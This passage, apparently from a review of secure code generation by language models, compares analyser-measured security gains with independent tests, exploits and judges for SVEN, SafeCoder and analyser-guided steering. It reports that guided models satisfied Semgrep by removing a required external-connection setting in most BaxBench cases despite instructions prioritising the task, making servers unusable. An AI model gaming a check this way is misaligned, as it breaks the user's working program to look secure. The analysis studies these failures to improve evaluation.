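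Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) reported in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that 10.2 per cent of SafeCoder's expected programs and 7.0 per cent of SVEN's were both secure and working on a separate set of Python tasks.

### Analyser findings compared with exploits and tests

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much a security gain can depend on how security is judged. The researchers gave models an analyser's warnings and had them rewrite the code, without training any models. In their own method, Steering, Semgrep checks the program after each new line. If it finds a problem, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning to the prompt and lets the model continue.

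They then measured the share of programs that worked and triggered no warning from Semgrep or Bandit, and the share that worked and passed an independent security check. The table shows the results of Steering for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models they tested.

| Benchmark | Independent check | Working, no warnings: before and after | Working, passed independent check: before and after |
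|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | Language-model judge | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% |
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 79.8% → 80.7% | 31.4% → 34.8% |
| BaxBench | Attacks on the running program | 43.3% → 44.8% | 38.9% → 28.6% |

On RiskyPy, Steering appeared to improve the code by 47 points according to the analysers, but by only 12 according to the independent judge. Across four analyser-guided methods and three models, all 12 gains were statistically significant when measured by the analysers, but only two were when measured by the independent judge.

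On BaxBench, attacks succeeded against fewer programs after Steering (22 per cent, down from 32), but mainly because more programs had stopped working. The tasks require a web server to accept connections from outside its container. Semgrep warns against this setting, and the models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions gave priority to the task. The server was then safe from attackers only because nobody, including its users, could reach it.

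The analysers also missed most of the problems that the security tests exposed on SecEvalPlus. Depending on the model, 62 to 87 per cent of the working programs failed at least one security test, and the analysers flagged only 4 to 6 per cent of those. On RiskyPy, whose developers had chosen tasks that trigger warnings, the analysers caught at least 80 per cent of the insecure programs. But 39 to 52 per cent of the working programs they flagged were safe, according to the judge.

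The RiskyPy judge's verdicts are uncertain. Two experts who labelled the same 50 programs agreed on only 66 per cent of them, and the judge's labels matched each expert's slightly more often than that. The benchmark also has just 73 tasks, so some modest improvements might not have shown up in the independent results.

Lunghi and colleagues did not test SVEN or SafeCoder, and a model responding to a warning may behave differently from one trained on secure examples. Their results are still relevant because SafeCoder's developers used CodeQL both to select fixes and to score the tuned models. Some of SafeCoder's original gain could likewise be an improvement in CodeQL scores but not in the security of the code.

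### Reasons the retests may be too harsh

A strict joint score can reject sound code because all three analysers must pass a program, so one false alarm is enough to fail it. The hand-checked sample suggests that this happens to at least a quarter of secure programs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) keeps the strict score as its main measure because it reflects whether code is ready to use, but adds SAFE@1 to give credit for partly working programs. Even with this adjustment, SVEN and SafeCoder did poorly in Dai and colleagues' test, where SAFE@1 fell significantly in seven of the ten comparisons on BigCodeBench.

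The results from Tessa and colleagues need more caution. They say that a program had to satisfy CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. Under that rule, SafeCoder's joint score could not exceed 3.0 per cent, the share of its programs that passed the unit tests as secure, but the reported score is 10.2 per cent. The joint scores almost exactly match GPT-4o's verdicts alone, which were 10.1 per cent for SafeCoder and 7.0 per cent for SVEN. If GPT-4o wrongly flags secure code as often as the language models that Dai and colleagues tested, these scores are too low. Tessa and colleagues also report no results for the untuned models, so the scores do not show whether tuning helped or hurt.

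False alarms matter less when a tuned model is compared with its own base model, since both face the same checks. The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. The original tests of SVEN and SafeCoder used scenarios that invite the weaknesses covered in training. Dai and colleagues used BigCodeBench, which consists of general programming tasks, and CodeQL found almost no flaws in the base models' answers. The tuning therefore had few flaws to fix, at least among those CodeQL can recognise, but plenty of working code to damage. This makes the test better evidence that tuning harms everyday programming than that it helps on risky tasks. CodeGuard+ is a fairer test of SVEN because many of its prompts come from the same source as SVEN's original scenarios, and SVEN produced a small gain on it.

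SafeCoder may also have been at a disadvantage. Its developers designed it to be part of a pretrained model's instruction tuning, but Quan and colleagues applied it to models that had already been instruction-tuned.

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the gains reported for different methods can't be compared because the studies use different datasets and analysers. Tests of both security and functionality have the same problem, since their tasks and security checks differ. For example, Wang and colleagues check security with CodeQL alone, whereas Dai and colleagues require that three analysers find no security problems.

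The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. Dai and colleagues chose them to match the original studies, and argue that the problems come from the methods' design rather than the particular models. Their results give some reason to doubt this. SafeCoder did not clearly harm Qwen2.5-Coder but significantly lowered the other four models' joint scores on BigCodeBench. A stronger model might be better at finding a working replacement for the code it has learned to avoid. Lunghi and colleagues found a similar pattern with warnings, which helped DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on one benchmark but did not significantly improve either of the older Qwen models on any.

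Larger models also need to be tested for security and correctness together. *SecureVibeBench* (2026) tests coding agents, systems that edit whole projects, on 105 tasks in C and C++. The best combination of agent and model solved 23.8 per cent of them both correctly and securely. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much larger than those in the SVEN and SafeCoder retests but no longer among the strongest. None of those retests applied SVEN or SafeCoder to a large current model, so the effect of either method on such a model is unknown.

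### Would filtered training data have the same problem?

Improta and colleagues also measured security and function on separate tasks when they filtered 4.4 million Python functions. Their two tuned models scored almost the same on HumanEval, but this is weak reassurance because HumanEval can miss losses in function. SafeCoder lowered HumanEval scores by only one or two points on average in its developers' tests, but when Dai and colleagues retested it on BigCodeBench, they found that it broke many working programs.

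Filtering probably does less damage because it adds no penalty for insecure tokens, so the model has no direct incentive to leave out a risky operation. The model also still learns from complete functions that people wrote for real projects. The main danger is that it sees fewer examples of tasks such as querying databases and may handle them less competently. Semgrep flagged only about 5 per cent of the functions, so this loss was probably small overall, though it could be larger for particular tasks.

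The analyser problem applies more directly here, because Improta and colleagues used Semgrep both to filter the training data and to assess the resulting model. Lunghi and colleagues found that a similar arrangement greatly overstated the benefit of guidance. An independent check of the filtered model might likewise show a much smaller improvement than the 45 per cent fall in security findings.

Unit tests and attacks on the output of the same two models would show whether the missing vulnerabilities had been replaced by safe, working code or by functions that no longer did their job. The tasks would have to be risky ones, though. On 1,000 of Improta and colleagues' everyday prompts, Semgrep would find at most about nine insecure functions from the model tuned on the full set and five from the other, which is too few to tell.
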